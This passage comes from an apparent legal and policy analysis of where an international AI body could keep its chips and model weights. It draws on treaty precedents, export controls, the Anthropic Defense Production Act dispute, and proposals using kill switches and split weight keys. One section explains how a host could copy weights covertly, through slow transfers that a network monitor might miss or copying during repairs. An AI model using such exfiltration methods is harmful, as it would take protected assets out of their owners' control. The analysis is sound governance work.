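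Nobody had seized anything, so there was no breach of article 10. In May a member of the British parliament asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, what law the BIS was subject to. Simon cited the 1930 convention and the charter, according to Hansard (1939). He also told the House of Commons that, because of the treaties protecting the BIS, the government could not stop the Bank of England from following the BIS's instructions.

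If this was right, the immunity made the loss harder to prevent. The Czechoslovak bank also held gold at the Bank of England in its own name, rather than through an international organisation. The Germans tried to get that gold too, but failed because Britain had frozen Czechoslovak assets. The gold held directly was safer than the gold protected by treaty because the British government was free to block its transfer.

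The BIS could have refused the order, or at least delayed it until someone established whether the officials in Prague were acting freely. But it had no clear rule to follow, and its board included central bankers from countries that were about to go to war with one another. In December 1939, nine months after the Czechoslovak transfer, it declared that it would avoid operations that helped one side in the war at the other's expense. This did not keep looted gold out of the bank. During the war the BIS accepted 3.7 tonnes that Germany had stolen from the Belgian and Dutch central banks and melted down to hide its origin. It returned the gold in 1948.

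Other central banks protected their reserves by moving them. The BIS helped ship more than 140 tonnes of gold from Europe to New York between June 1938 and June 1940. The BIS itself left Basel, on the German border, for a hotel in the Swiss mountains from May to October 1940. Switzerland respected the bank's immunity throughout the war, but it was never the state trying to get the gold.

An organisation that held model weights for several governments would need a rule for situations like that of March 1939, in which an instruction is correctly signed but the signatory may have been coerced. The rule could require approval from officials in more than one country, or impose an automatic delay when a member's government falls.

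### Estonian records in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its public administration online, and losing its servers could leave it unable to establish who owned a house or who was a citizen. It therefore keeps backups in Luxembourg that could help keep the government running if someone destroyed the systems at home (Euronews, 2019). A fact sheet from the country's digital programme lists ten sets of records for the Luxembourg site, including the population register, the land register and the court files (e-Estonia, 2020).

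People call the site a data embassy. International law already protects embassies and their archives, but Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Laura Kask, a lawyer who worked on the project, as saying that Estonia did not want to be "the first to go to court" to find out whether those rules covered servers. Estonia instead signed a separate treaty with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017.

Luxembourg's government presented its data-hosting treaty with Estonia to parliament in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017). Luxembourg rents Estonia a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia owns the equipment inside. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, and its courts may not order a search or seizure. The equipment is immune from all legal process. The treaty classes the stored data as Estonian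 state archives, which makes them inviolable too. Luxembourg must protect the premises to the same standard as its own, which according to its government means meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

The Luxembourg government told parliament that Estonia's data centre there is not legally an embassy and that the convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, overstated the centre's status when he told Euronews that it was "our territory, our jurisdiction". The treaty is subject to international and EU law, and Luxembourg's law applies where they leave gaps. The treaty gives people no immunity, so Luxembourg could prosecute an Estonian technician for a crime committed on the site. Estonia's machine room has about the same protection as an organisation's inviolable premises.

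Two provisions on access matter most. The first requires Luxembourg to let in Estonia's authorised representative, a right Estonia needs because Luxembourg's government owns the building that contains the room. The second presumes Estonia's consent to entry in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action and could threaten safety. This is reasonable for a building with heavy electrical equipment, but a dishonest host could use a false alarm to get an engineer to the servers. The treaty does not require Luxembourg to record or report such an entry, whereas Kazakhstan has to do so for the uranium.

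No clause of the treaty mentions copying, but copying the records would still break it, because it exempts the archives from search and protects the confidentiality of the centre's communications. Estonia's practical protection is encryption, which the treaty expressly allows for its official communications. If Estonia encrypts a backup and keeps the keys at home, a copy of the disk is of little use without them. But if Estonia has to run services from Luxembourg during a crisis, the machines there will need the keys, and the data will be readable in their memory while the services run. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation reports that an Estonian agency is responsible for the site's security, so Estonia does not have to give the keys to its host.

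The treaty addresses part of the problem that the BIS failed to solve. Either side can end it with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If no such person can be identified, Luxembourg has to protect the archives as it would its own and release them only to a "legal representative" of Estonia. This would help if another country occupied Estonia and installed a government that asked for the servers. But the treaty does not define "legal representative", so in practice Luxembourg would decide which Estonian government to recognise. The clause also applies only after the treaty ends, so an occupier might do better to keep the treaty in force and appoint a new authorised representative.

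Luxembourg is not known to have tested the arrangement by trying to enter. Luxembourg and Estonia are allies in NATO and the EU, and Luxembourg would gain little from Estonia's land register. It also has a business reason to honour the arrangement. Its government described the project as part of a plan to become a centre of digital trust in Europe and perhaps the world, and noted that international organisations already had data centres there. A second state, Monaco, agreed in 2021 to keep a backup of its data in Luxembourg.

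Other governments have since extended the idea to AI. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for "virtual data embassies" to support AI and cloud computing in both countries. That April Saudi Arabia published a draft "Global AI Hub" law, which would let foreign governments operate data centres in the kingdom under their own law if they signed a treaty with it. These are offers to governments and their companies, but an international organisation could ask for similar terms.

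The Gulf offers also serve a different purpose from Estonia's backups in Luxembourg, since they would supply electricity and chips for running models. A government or organisation that accepted one might have nowhere else to run its models, so the host could seriously harm it by cutting the power, without touching the data.

### Payment messages in the United States

Swift carries the instructions that banks send one another, with details such as the names of the payer and the recipient, but it does not hold or move money. In 2005 it handled about 2.5 billion of these instructions. It had one operating centre in Europe and one in the United States, and each kept every message for 124 days so that banks could recover their records after a technical failure or a dispute. The US centre therefore stored a copy of the message even when a payment went from Madrid to Milan.

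After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury sent Swift's American centre administrative subpoenas, orders from an official to produce information. Swift had complied with 64 of them by the time European regulators investigated in 2006, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, the EU's group of data protection authorities. The subpoenas covered transactions that related or might relate to terrorism, including payments inside Europe. Swift negotiated limits on how the Treasury could use the data. It transferred messages into a "black box" owned by the US government, where the Treasury searched for its suspects.

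Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September the Belgian data protection authority found a "hidden, systematic, massive and long-term violation" of European principles, and the Working Party also found Swift in breach. Swift replied that the American authorities had imposed the disclosure on its American branch, entirely on American soil, and that Belgian law did not apply. In December 2008, after a longer investigation, the Belgian authority concluded that Swift had complied with Belgian law, as Swift (2008) announced. The authority acknowledged the difficult position of private organisations in such cases, according to *SWIFT receives clean bill of health* (Van Overstraeten and Cumbley, 2009). Swift risked penalties in the United States for refusing the subpoenas and in Europe for obeying them.

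Swift changed its legal position by moving the data. In 2007 it announced a redesign to add capacity, reduce costs and "allay data privacy concerns" about the subpoenas. From January 2010, messages between customers in its European zone stayed in its European and Swiss centres. Swift (2010) explained that anyone who wanted them would have to use the courts and procedures of the countries hosting those centres.

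The redesign was going to cut the United States off from much of the data it had been receiving, so before the change took effect it asked the EU for a treaty to preserve its access, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010). The two sides signed an interim agreement in November 2009. On 11 February 2010 the European Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Parliament throws out United States-EU Swift agreement* (2010) reported. A revised treaty took effect that August.

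The Americans therefore regained access, but on terms that Europe had negotiated. Europol, the EU's police agency, must check each American data request against the treaty, and European officials regularly review the programme. European governments also use the programme. In the three years to November 2021, they and Europol asked the Treasury to run 508 searches and received nearly 48,000 leads, according to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). The redesign moved the decision about access from a company under subpoena to governments that could bargain over it and that wanted the programme to continue.

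Some messages still go to the United States. Swift's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three centres, in the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. The Dutch and Swiss centres serve a European zone, and the American and Swiss ones a transatlantic zone. A message between the zones, such as a payment from Paris to New York, is held in all three centres. Most countries outside Europe and the United States can ask to change zones, so a government that distrusts American subpoenas can at least keep its banks' payments to Europe out of the American centre. Swift encrypts messages in transit and in storage, but its central systems must decrypt some to check that they are valid, so encryption cannot fully protect the data from someone who controls those systems.

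Swift's Swiss data centre has no diplomatic immunity. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Swiss police gave it extra protection against sabotage, according to de Boer's *SWIFT HQ in Switzerland to be given police protection to avoid sabotage*. The fear was that someone might attack it because Swift had disconnected several Russian banks. EU law required Swift to disconnect them, even though it kept some of its computers in a neutral country.

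### What protected each asset

It is hard to tell how much the treaties covering the uranium and the Estonian servers protect them, because neither host has tried to take anything. The treaties have settled ordinary matters that could have caused disputes, such as who pays for electricity and who may enter. In the two cases where a government did want the asset, immunity from seizure did not protect the gold, and Swift had no such immunity.

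Immunity from legal process like the UN's would probably have helped Swift by letting it refuse the first subpoena. The Treasury would then have needed Swift's consent or had to ask an intelligence agency to collect the messages secretly. Ordinary European law did give Swift some protection, but only after Swift had moved the data to places where European authorities could enforce that law.

Spare copies protect against loss but create another place from which someone can take the data. Estonia could lose its backup servers in Luxembourg and carry on with those at home, much as the International Criminal Court could change its office software because a substitute existed. Swift's American centre also gave banks a backup, but it exposed a full set of European payment records to American subpoenas. Gold and uranium cannot be copied, but the IAEA could replace lost fuel if it had the money and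 a willing seller. Russia and the United States also keep reserves, so losing the IAEA's fuel bank would be expensive but probably not disastrous.

The best explanation for the lack of interference in Kazakhstan and Luxembourg is that neither host has a motive. Each would risk a valuable reputation for something it hardly needs. But founders also have to consider what other states might want. Czechoslovak gold left London for Germany even though Britain had nothing to gain from sending it.

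The United States had a strong motive to read Swift's payment messages, and it could do so without stopping the service or driving customers away. The Treasury used the data for more than four years before the public knew. If Kazakhstan took the uranium, by contrast, the IAEA would find broken seals and missing cylinders.

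## An AI body's computers and model weights under these rules

Suppose governments create an AI body by treaty and keep all its equipment in one state. The body has 100,000 AI chips, which with their servers, network and cooling draw about 140 megawatts of electricity. It also has a trained model with 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2 terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

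A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send the two-terabyte file abroad in about 27 minutes. The chips are much harder to move. If eight of them share a server weighing 130 kilograms, as in systems built around Nvidia's H100 chip, the servers alone weigh about 1,600 tonnes. The power connection cannot be moved, and a new one of that size usually takes years to get.

Training such a model also ties the body to the site for months. Researchers usually estimate the work at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that the model learns from. With 40 trillion tokens, that comes to about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 H100s between four and five months at 40 per cent of their top speed. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which shortens the run.

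An international AI body would have none of the UN's protections unless its own treaty granted them. Without such a treaty, it would be an ordinary tenant and customer, and the police could search its machines with a warrant. In a generous case, the founders would copy the wording of the General Convention into their treaty, and the host would sign an agreement like the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement. Even then, the treaty would bind only the states that had joined it.

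### What counts as premises, property and archives

The body could own its building, lease a hall in a company's data centre and install its own machines there, or rent the company's machines. There seems to be no ruling on whether a leased data hall counts as "premises". The test so far has been what work is done in a building, not who owns it, so the body would have a good claim that a hall it leases, locks and uses only for its own machines qualifies.

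The body's claim that the hall is its premises weakens as the company's control over the hall grows. If the company's technicians can enter whenever they like, the host can argue that the body is a customer rather than an occupier. If the body only rents time on shared machines, it has no premises there to protect. Even a strong claim covers only the hall. The transformers, chillers and fibre connections usually serve the whole building and belong to the company, so police with a warrant against the company could switch them off without entering the body's premises.

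The 1947 Agreement avoids this argument by drawing the headquarters district on a map, but a site elsewhere needs a supplemental agreement. Section 4 of the treaty, as the United Nations signed it, is a useful precedent. It lets the UN put its radio and telecommunications facilities outside the district where efficient operation requires it. American authorities "will, on request" arrange premises for them and bring those premises into the district, on terms that both sides settle. The drafters knew that some equipment would not fit in Manhattan, and an AI body's founders could give its host the same duty to help find room for data centres.

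Weights raise a different problem because they could fall under section 3 of the General Convention, which protects property, or section 4, which protects archives and documents. Weights that the body trained itself are an asset in the ordinary sense, even if lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers them.

It is less clear whether the weights are also documents. A host could argue that a document records something for people to read, and that weights are more like a machine part. But the 1963 convention on consular relations counts tapes, ciphers and codes among a consulate's archives, so the idea has long covered more than readable paper. Section 4 also covers "all documents" in general. The better reading is that weights fall under both clauses, but founders should add the words "model weights" to the treaty rather than leave the question to a judge.

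The distinction between property and documents matters most if a company owns the weights and only licenses them to the body. Section 3 would not protect the file, because it is not the body's property. Section 4 would protect it if weights count as documents, because that section also covers documents the organisation holds but does not own. Section 9 of the 1947 Agreement bars the seizure of private property within the headquarters district, so it would also protect a company's licensed file and leased chips there, but not in a data centre elsewhere.

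| Arrangement | Property clause (section 3) | Documents clause (section 4) | What the host could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body owns the weights and the chips | Covers both | Probably covers the weights | Put pressure on suppliers of power, parts and network links |
| The body owns the weights and rents the chips | Covers the weights only | Probably covers the weights | Give orders to the company that owns the chips |
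| The body licenses the weights and owns the chips | Covers the chips only | Probably covers the copy it holds | Make the company end the licence |
| The body uses a model on a company's servers | Covers neither | Covers only the body's own records | Make the company cut off access |

### Entry, seizure and copying

A police raid on the site would publicly break sections 3 and 9. A host that took the site intact would have the chips, the weights and the power supply, and could run the model the same day unless the body had erased or locked the weights. The body might keep a copy by sending the weights to another member state, which takes only 27 minutes, but the host controls the cables and would probably cut them first.

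The usual remedy for a seizure is an order to return what the host took, with compensation. For chips, this remedy would be worth less each year because they become outdated quickly. A body that waited three years for an award might get back machines it no longer wanted. The founders could instead ask for a fixed sum for each day of lost use, payable from the day of entry, which would at least make delay expensive for the host.

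Covert copying breaks the same clauses, but the body may never find out. A transfer at 10 gigabits a second would stand out on a network monitor, but a slower one could go unnoticed among backups and software updates. The file would take about 44 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second, and about 18 and a half days at 10 megabits. Someone could also copy it to a drive during a repair.

If an AI body rents its data hall, the host country may find it easier to act through the company that owns the hall. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use computing companies to help regulate AI developers. These companies already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these, a company could probably tell whether a customer was training a large model and how much compute it had used. It could also cut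 the customer off. Finer details, such as the training data, would require access to the customer's code. The proposal was meant for domestic oversight, but a host country that could give the company orders could get the same information about an international body and have its computing cut off.

Proof would be hard to get, though perhaps not impossible. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain could not show directly who had laid mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice allowed it to rely more freely on inference, because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. The body could make the same argument if the host's officials had unrecorded access to a data centre. A headquarters agreement could go further and require the host to explain any entry missing from the log.

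Even if the body proved its case, a tribunal could do little more than order the host not to use the model, and checking compliance would require inspecting the host's intelligence agencies. The harm would at least lessen over time, because a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear.

### Electricity, staff and court orders

A host could do the most damage to daily work by interfering with the electricity. Section 17 of the 1947 Agreement, which ranks the UN's needs with the "similar needs of essential agencies", was written with offices in mind. An office building's need for light is similar to a ministry's, but an AI body's computers could need 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average and more than most ministries need. The host could argue that the body's needs are "similar" only to those of other data centres, and then disconnect its computers along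 with theirs during a heatwave.

Diesel generators would help only briefly. Running the whole site on them would take roughly 900,000 litres a day, or about thirty tanker lorries, and the host controls the roads. A power cut would not destroy the weights, because engineers save a training run at intervals, but the body would lose the work done since the last save and the time until power returned. Repeated short outages could stretch a five-month run to a year without any single one looking like a breach.

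The host could also use Section 18 against the body. This section requires the host to prevent nearby land use from obstructing the UN's work, but it also requires the UN to take "all reasonable steps" not to spoil its neighbours' amenities. That is a small burden for an office tower, but a data centre's neighbours may complain about generator noise, water use and new power lines, and the host could cite their complaints when restricting the site.

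A better clause would state the supply in megawatts and make the host answerable for the grid company, much as Kazakhstan is for the operator of the IAEA's fuel store. It would also name a standing arbitrator who could order reconnection within days, because forming a tribunal under a clause like section 21 would take too long.

For staff, the rules depend on where the data centre is and who employs the engineer. Sections 11 to 13 of the 1947 Agreement protect travel to and from the headquarters district, so they would not help an engineer travelling to a data centre outside it. The General Convention has no such limit. According to the United Nations' text, officials, their spouses and dependent relatives, and member states' representatives on their way to meetings are immune from immigration restrictions. The list of protections for experts on missions is shorter. It includes freedom from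 arrest and the privileges they need to work independently, but does not specifically mention immigration.

An inspector employed by the body would be an official, but an outside specialist hired for one inspection would probably be an expert. Member states might also send their own people to check that the body was running only what it had declared. Contractors who repair chips and cooling systems would be the most exposed, because the Convention gives them no status. The 1947 Agreement would cover them only as people invited on official business, and only for journeys to the district.

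American export rules are another obstacle, because they treat giving controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A Chinese engineer with a visa might still need a licence to read a chip manual. The founders could reduce these risks by having the host issue multi-year visas when staff are appointed and by naming contractors' employees in the agreement. With remote administration, some engineers wouldn't need to travel, but intruders would have another way in.

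Courts are a smaller threat if the treaty gives the body full immunity. In its opinion on the Malaysian defamation suits, the International Court of Justice advised that a government must tell its courts when the UN asserts immunity, and that the courts must decide the immunity question first and without delay. An early ruling would matter to an AI body because a temporary order to stop using a model, perhaps in a dispute about its training data, could harm the body before any trial.

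An order against a third party is harder to stop than one against the body. A creditor of the data-centre company could ask a judge to seize the building, or a prosecutor could demand the company's records. The General Convention protects UN property "by whomsoever held", so the company could answer that the body's servers and files are immune. But it might not argue this, because it would face the penalties for refusing and the body would get the benefit. The agreement should oblige the host to appear in court and defend the immunity.

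The home state of the company operating the data centre can also demand data. American and Chinese laws both require companies to hand over certain data wherever they store it. If an American company operated the body's data centre in Switzerland, a Swiss promise of immunity would not bind American prosecutors. The body could claim immunity from them only if the United States had joined its treaty.

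### Emergency powers over AI developers

In February 2026, American officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and use Anthropic's software even if the company did not agree, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). The Act is an emergency law from the Korean War that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use the models of Anthropic, which makes Claude, without its contract's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

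The Defense Production Act contains two main powers of compulsion (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The first lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Agencies use it routinely, and it would have given the Pentagon Anthropic's ordinary product sooner. The second lets the president make a company accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary. The government used this power to ration metals in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies in the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have rarely considered it.

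It is unclear whether the Act can force a company to make something it does not already sell. The government could have argued that Claude without the contractual limits was the same product on new terms, and Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of the product. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording on allocation may favour the government. An order to retrain the model to remove its safety behaviour would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the order might compel the company to express values it rejects. Regulations also let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

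The government apparently dropped the threat within days, according to the legal publication Lawfare. It instead designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain under two separate laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked a government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from dealing with it.

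In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the argument that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

An AI body whose treaty copied section 3 would be much better protected than Anthropic. The section forbids "requisition", whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action. An order to hand over chips or remove a model's limits would plainly break it, and an order to put the host's army first in the queue would probably count as "any other form of interference". In an American court, the treaty would prevail over an older and more general statute unless Congress had clearly meant to override it.

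The body's suppliers would have no such protection. The government could order a data-centre company to give its capacity to the military, or a manufacturer to send replacement chips elsewhere. Neither order would apply to the body's own property, although the body could argue that its contracts are "assets". It could not expect damages from the company, because the Act protects firms that break a contract by obeying an order. The founders could partly address this by extending the ranking in section 17 to cover compute, spare parts and repairs as well as electricity. In an emergency, the body's orders for them would then have the same priority as those of the host's own essential agencies.

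A body that licensed its model would be even more exposed. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October the government had an unpublished framework that worked like a licensing system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a body whose members are mostly foreign governments could have trouble renewing its model licence.

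The Defense Production Act was set to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it, as it has many times. President Trump said in September that this Act and other existing laws were enough to rein in dangerous AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that experts warn nobody has tested such laws on the most advanced models. This uncertainty can help the government. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage". A small organisation in a dispute with its host might give way to a threat that would fail in court.

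### Chips, weights and export controls

The General Convention's exemption for official goods, in section 7(b), covers exports as well as imports. Section 13(d) of the 1947 Agreement does not conflict with this, because the control over property that it leaves to the United States covers only entry and is subject to the Convention. As written, these clauses allow the UN to bring a crate of chips into the United States and later take it out again, even if American export law prohibits it.

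The exemption covers only articles "imported or exported by the United Nations", so the UN must ship them itself. If a manufacturer sends chips straight to a company that rents them to the UN, the manufacturer is the exporter and needs any licence the law requires. The articles must also be for official use. Chips that train the body's own model would qualify, but the host could object to chips on which the body sells computing time.

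Weights fit the clause less well because the French text says *objets*, which suggests physical things. A drive holding the weights would then be exempt, while the same file sent over a network might not be. Other clauses may cover electronic transfers. Section 9 of the Convention forbids censorship of the UN's official communications, and section 10 lets the UN use codes and sealed bags. An encrypted file that one UN office sends to another is arguably an official communication, whatever it contains. Section 7(c) exempts publications, so a body that released its weights publicly would have a strong argument for exemption, though it would also give up control of them.

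The United States would probably dispute this. An AI body's founders would do better to name chips and model weights in the treaty and ask the main supplier states to write matching exceptions into their export rules. American regulations already include such an exception for equipment that the IAEA uses in nuclear safeguards.

American law currently has no special control on model weights, though a January 2025 rule nearly introduced one. The rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports, would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models anywhere in the world. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and set a presumption of refusal, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The hypothetical model would have been over this threshold, at 5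 × 10^26 operations, if it used all its parameters for every token, and under it if it used a tenth of them. The Trump administration formally removed the classification for weights in November 2026.

Weights could still come under controls despite its removal. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Defense Department official, vowed to use export controls, among other tools, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. If a body planned to leave the United States with its weights, the law might change before it left.

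Chips are under much tighter control, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 also covers who uses them. Until then, remote use was largely unregulated under American law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could therefore go to a third country to rent chips that could not legally be shipped to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the rule was meant to stop such arrangements from getting round the limits on shipments.

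The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, less than 1 per cent of the body's 100,000 chips.

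An AI body with China among its members could cross that line without meaning to help Chinese industry. If it tested a Chinese company's model on a thousand of its own chips, it would arguably be providing compute "for" that company. Splitting the test between two sites would not avoid this, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies when a centre changes what it does with chips it already has. Centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to get a licence or may face limits on future exports. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about these earlier arrangements contestable, but a body that needs new chips every year may prefer to avoid a dispute.

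The rule also affects the choice of host. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for many American-owned users. In Singapore, an international body might find it easier to rent chips from an American company than to own them, but it would then lose the protection for property it owns. An organisation based in Shanghai could not avoid needing a licence by putting its data centre abroad, because the Bureau's guidance of May 2026 applies an existing licence requirement to entities with headquarters in China even when the chips go elsewhere.

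An international AI body would probably find it hard to avoid American influence altogether. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, using public sources to identify who ran each one. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total by value, because theirs were larger. For projects with AI uses, the share was 56 per cent. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs.

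The survey combines this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 gives about 76 per cent of capacity over which the American government could claim legal authority, through either territory or the operator. Richardson and colleagues rightly call this a rough first estimate. They use money as a stand-in for capacity, their data end in the third quarter of 2024, and they found no operator for 36 per cent of the value. Chinese projects are probably missing, and the 54 per cent comes from a count of the very largest operators' centres. A legal claim also may not give the American government control, since the host country may tell the operator to refuse.

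The finding about chips matters more to an AI body than the 76 per cent figure. The body could avoid an American operator by running its own site or hiring a local company, although local companies accounted for only 11 per cent of the value in the survey. To avoid American chips, it would almost certainly have to accept slower ones or depend on China.

### Would any host keep its word?

Some people will think these clauses don't matter, because a government that believed AI would decide its security would take the model whatever it had signed. There is evidence for this. In 1988 the American government said it would close the PLO's office regardless of its treaty obligations, when far less was at stake. In 2026 it spent months trying to punish one of the country's leading companies over two conditions in a contract. In a war, a general seems unlikely to leave 100,000 chips idle because of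 a headquarters agreement.

But governments would differ in how much they had to gain, so "any host" is too strong. US companies have better models than the hypothetical body is likely to have. A cluster of 100,000 chips was among the world's largest in 2024, and companies have built much bigger ones since. Seizing the body's site would add only a little to what the United States already had, and would start a quarrel with every other member.

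A small host with no AI industry would gain more from seizing the body's computers and model weights, but could make less use of them. The chips would fail at a steady rate, and the United States could block replacements. The foreign engineers would leave. Dependence on an American supplier is a weakness when the United States objects to the body's work, but it would help protect the body against seizure by its host. That protection would disappear if the United States were the host or were acting together with it.

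The Anthropic dispute also suggests that even an angry government prefers a measure it can defend in court, which gives the exact wording of a treaty some value. The Pentagon threatened to compel the company, then used a measure closer to ordinary purchasing decisions. A court still struck down part of it. This is only modest reassurance, because the Pentagon could turn to other AI companies and so did not need to win, and because an international body might lack the constitutional rights behind the San Francisco ruling.

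The threat of political consequences may be enough to deter most plausible hosts from a peacetime seizure, because a government that sent in troops would have to explain itself to the other members, chip suppliers and every organisation on its territory. That threat is a poor defence against covert copying and does little to prevent slow visas or an unreliable power supply.

The host's temptation to break its word would also depend on how good the body's model was. An intelligence agency would have little use for a model a year behind those of the host's own companies, though it might copy it out of habit. If the model was the only one of its kind, the host would have a stronger motive than any government had in the known cases of uranium, gold or bank records.

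## Designs that reduce a host's physical hold

A host that wanted an AI body's model badly enough might break a treaty to get it. The founders can prepare by making a seized model useless without other governments' help, and by keeping enough equipment elsewhere for the work to continue. These precautions conflict to some extent, because every extra site that runs the model is another place where someone could copy it.

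### Where published proposals would put the computers

Proposals for a joint AI project often take CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as their model. CERN straddles the Swiss-French border, but its two hosts share one set of accelerators, so either could stop much of the work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the comparison misleading because CERN's research has little military use. Belfield instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, similar to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Its computers would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, and the American government would probably make the decisions after consulting the allies. An ally that disagreed could leave, but the chips it had helped pay for would stay in the United States.

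Under the IAEA model, companies and governments keep their own chips, and an agency checks how they use them. Belfield also outlines such an agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes adding chips that certify their own compliance, with audits when someone disputes the result. The agency's host state would have little to seize apart from confidential inspection reports. But every state under inspection would control the inspectors' visas and their access to the site.

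*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty along these lines. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. The hypothetical AI body's run, at 5 × 10^26, would be 500 times the limit, so the body would need a special exemption. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility.

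The draft leaves the chips under the control of the state where they are located, and inspectors may not take away data or storage devices. The article that gives inspectors their power to refuse does not cover their visas or immunity. Disputes go to an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so neither could be found in breach without its own agreement. As a last resort, members may sabotage or bomb hardware that someone is using to build superintelligence, but they should normally try milder measures first, including visa bans. A visa ban on a rival's inspectors would obstruct the monitoring on which the treaty depends.

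A third model is Intelsat, which ran a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States and its allies set it up in 1964 under quickly negotiated interim agreements that gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate, and the final terms, in force from 1973, capped its share at 40 per cent. The comparison with an AI body is weakest on hosting, because Intelsat's most valuable equipment was in orbit, outside any state's territory, and its members could own their ground stations.

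Forethought's later plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), goes furthest in dividing a host's control. It describes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members, with half of its computers in the United States and the rest in other founding states. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The AI's weights would be encrypted and split among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Forethought says these measures are meant to prevent the United States from taking over the data centres once they have produced AGI.

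The note is marked as work in progress, and its draft treaty covers much less than the plan. The draft keeps the rule on location but omits the kill switches and the split weights, and it has no clauses on immunity, arbitration or withdrawal. Enforcing the project's agreements would be a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. Since the United States would hold at least 52 per cent, it could block any enforcement against itself as host.

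Other plans leave the question open. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that mid-sized "bridge powers" share infrastructure and pool the first and largest stage of training, so one of their first arguments would be over where to put the site. The new AI organisation in Shanghai already has a host, but Xinhua's account of its founding agreement, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), covers principles and aims, such as "beneficial, safe and fair" AI, and does not mention custody of equipment.

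### Splitting the key

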